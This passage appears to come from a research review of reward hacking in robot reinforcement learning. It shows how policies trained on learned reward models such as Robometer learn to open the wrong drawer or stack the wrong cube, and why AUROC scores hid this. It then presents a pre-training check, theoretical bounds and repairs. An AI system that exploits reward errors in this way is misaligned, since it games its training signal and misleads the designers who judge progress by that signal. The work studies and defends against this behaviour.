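*RARM* reports that its progress estimates stayed close to a straight line when the researchers added glare, a green tint, a black box or a tilted perspective to a video. But they altered only one video, which showed a successful attempt, and a model that tracked only elapsed time would have produced a perfectly straight line from it. A failed attempt would have been a better test, because the correct progress estimates would not form a straight line.

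Extra objects in the scene differ from other visual changes because the robot can act on them. A reward model may correctly score a video with a second drawer in view and still give a high score when the robot opens that drawer instead of the intended one.

### Why a small error can still produce a bad policy

All these tests use behaviour recorded before training, but training changes the behaviour. *CriticHack* cites a theoretical result by Fluri and colleagues (ICML 2025) that low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret (lost true reward) after optimisation.

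Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 recorded attempts at opening the middle drawer and is exactly right on 990 of them. In the other ten, the robot opens the upper drawer and the model gives a score of 1 instead of 0. The average error is only 0.01, but a policy that always opens the upper drawer gets full reward every time, the same as a policy that always succeeds, so the reward doesn't steer training away from it.

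The average error gives a guarantee if it is small compared with the share of the data made up by the rarest behaviour the policy could learn. If a behaviour makes up a share p of the data and the average error is e, the average error on that behaviour is at most e/p. In the example, p and e are both 0.01, so the limit is 1 and the guarantee is useless. If e were 0.0001, the limit would be 0.01. If that limit holds for every behaviour the policy could produce, the model can score its top-ranked policy at most 0.01 too high and the best policy at most 0.01 too low, so the top-ranked policy is at most 0.02 worse than the best.

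Long tasks make this condition very hard to meet. If making an espresso takes eight steps and each can go three different ways, there are 6,561 combinations. Even if a robot's recordings covered them evenly, which they never do, each combination would make up only 0.015% of the data.

The other way to get a guarantee is to keep the new policy close to the old one, so that its behaviour still resembles the data. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a bound of this kind. Let r be the correlation between the learned and the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and let χ² measure how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the old. Then

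true gain ≥ (1/r) × (learned gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where each gain is in standard deviations of the reward concerned. With r = 0.8, a learned gain of 0.5 and χ² = 0.25, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25. If the policy moves further for the same learned gain, so that χ² = 1, the bound drops to −0.125 and the true reward may have fallen. The theorem ensures that the result is near the best possible only if the starting policy already was, which is rarely so for a robot that needs practice.

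*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work with a training objective that maximises a pessimistic estimate of the true gain. It counts a policy as reward hacking when its true reward falls below that of the starting policy. If success is the true reward, this definition misses a policy that succeeds more often but also does something wrong more often.

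### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* found this pattern in a simulated task where a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the drawer above it already partly open. A run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot didn't complete the task but opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

They began with a policy trained on demonstrations, which succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. In the main experiment, the reward was Robometer's success probability at the end of the attempt. As a control, they ran the same training with the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

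| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The +1.6 in the last row is well within the margin of error, so the true signal raised only the success rate. All five policies trained on Robometer's success probability opened the wrong drawer more often than before. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and concluded that the reward was working.

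The developers' recipe rewards progress at every step and ends the attempt when the success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of 4,464 drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures would have passed this threshold, compared with 73% of the real successes.

### Why the accuracy figure looked good

Robometer also passed the usual accuracy check, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but 0.539 when the researchers compared successes with only the wrong-object failures.

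The overall figure is an average, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures. In the other 352, the robot mostly made little progress, and against those the AUROC was 0.914:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

The overall figure depends mostly on failures that are easy to recognise, so Robometer would still have scored 0.76 if it had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had ranked them all correctly.

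### Which outcomes become more common

The researchers explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy (the KL divergence), then the best policy's probability for each attempt is the starting policy's probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

When β is large, the policy changes only a little, and exp(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β. Let m be the average score of the attempts with some outcome, and M the average score of all attempts. The outcome's new share is then approximately

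new share = old share × (1 + (m − M)/β)

An outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, M is 0.32. The table shows the result for β = 2, with the average for other failures worked out from the remaining figures:

| Outcome | Average score | Old share | Multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
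| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 1.16 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 1.145 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 0.93 | 64.0% |

Training makes both successes and wrong-object failures more common, and attempts that get nowhere less common. Wrong-object failures can become more common even if the reward model ranks every success above them.

The approximation predicts the direction of the change better than its size. When the researchers applied the full formula to the 512 starting attempts, with β set to match the rise in score from training, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. Across eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only shift probability between things the robot already does, while training can also create new behaviour.

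When training optimizes the reward more strongly, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a separate experiment, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing somewhat different movements. In one run with Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. With the true reward, the same method reached 54 successes. A designer would at least notice this problem, because the success rate drops.

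### Predicting the result on a stacking task

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so the researchers could test it by making predictions before training. They chose a task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and colour had little effect on the choice. Wrong stacks therefore competed with correct ones, and the relevant comparison was between the average for wrong stacks and the average for correct stacks.

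Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only when a near-red decoy was in the favoured position. In that layout, Robometer scored wrong stacks 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, and training raised wrong stacks from 20% of attempts to 69%. With the two cubes swapped, training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%. The researchers also predicted no increase in a third layout, where the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue, and wrong stacks again fell to zero.

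The swapped layout also shows how the rule can be misapplied. Wrong stacks there averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts, so someone who used the drawer comparison would have predicted an increase in wrong stacks. Predicting correctly required knowing that the policy was choosing between positions. The designer therefore has to study how the policy behaves before deciding which averages to compare.

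### A check before training

*CriticHack* turns the rule into a procedure:

1. Run the starting policy on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with.

The researchers used 120 to 512 attempts for this, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. At 30 seconds per video, watching 120 attempts takes an hour.

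The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. The table leaves out the layout with two decoy colours. "Re-rendered" refers to a repaired version of Robometer's reward.

| Study | Average, wrong object | Average of competing attempts | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
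| Drawer, Robometer's own recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14% → 26% |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
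| Stacking, decoy in favoured position, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20% → 0% |

The check relies on the sign of the gap, not its size, which doesn't predict the size of the increase very well. In the first drawer layout, RoboReward's gap is about half of Robometer's, but the damage was the same.

### Repairing the reward

When a reward fails the check, training more gently doesn't solve the problem. In the second drawer layout, success and wrong-object failures rose together at every measured point, so stopping early to limit the failures also limits the gains in success. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the problem worse, because Robometer doesn't connect either instruction to the right drawer.

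The researchers also tried giving no reward whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction didn't name. But in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre. With this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts.

Their successful repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After an attempt, the simulator goes back to each of the eight scored frames, returns every unnamed object to its starting position, and draws the scene again for Robometer to score. If the robot pulled the upper drawer open, the new images show the gripper pulling back while that drawer stays where it was, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. If the robot opened the middle drawer and bumped the upper one, the middle drawer is still open in the new images and the attempt keeps its high score.

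With this reward, drawer success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same as with the true completion signal. In the stacking layout where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. Redrawing the images without resetting the objects didn't help, so the improvement comes from the reset.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore and redraw every attempt, and someone has to list the objects the instruction names. It therefore suits policies that train in simulation. A robot practising in a real kitchen can't redraw its recorded video with the other drawer back in place.

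A small classifier that predicts success may be more practical there. In the second drawer layout, the researchers trained one on 384 labelled attempts, many of them made by policies already trained against a reward. Using it as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier needs only camera images, but its training labels came from the simulator and it works for only one task.

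### The same policies on a real robot

The researchers then ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm, with a cabinet and cameras arranged as in the simulation. The policies had trained only in simulation. Each row covers 120 attempts, and every trained row combines three separately trained policies:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
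| Trained on Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the re-rendered reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's reward nearly tripled the wrong-object failures. The difference from training on true completion is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. The success rates of the three trained groups are too close to tell apart. The check also worked on real videos of the starting policy, where wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

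### What to watch during training

The learned score can't reveal these errors during training, because it rises whether the robot is improving or exploiting a mistake. In Gumbsch and colleagues' nut-and-peg test, the reward climbed while the true success rate stayed at zero. Someone has to judge a sample of attempts without using the score and record whether and how the robot failed.

The sample of attempts judged before and after training can't be very small. If wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 25%, judging 100 attempts at each point gives a difference of about twice its standard error, which is barely detectable. In an earlier real-robot trial with 40 attempts per policy, wrong-object failures went from 22.5% to 37.5%, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

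The evidence for the check comes from two short tasks and one kind of mistake, which the researchers had defined in advance. A long task has many more ways to go wrong. The formula applies to any outcome that a person can label, so a designer could also use it for attempts in which the robot closes the drawer without putting the cup inside. If those attempts score above the average of the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make them more common. But the check can't detect a mistake that nobody thought to label, or one that the starting policy never makes.
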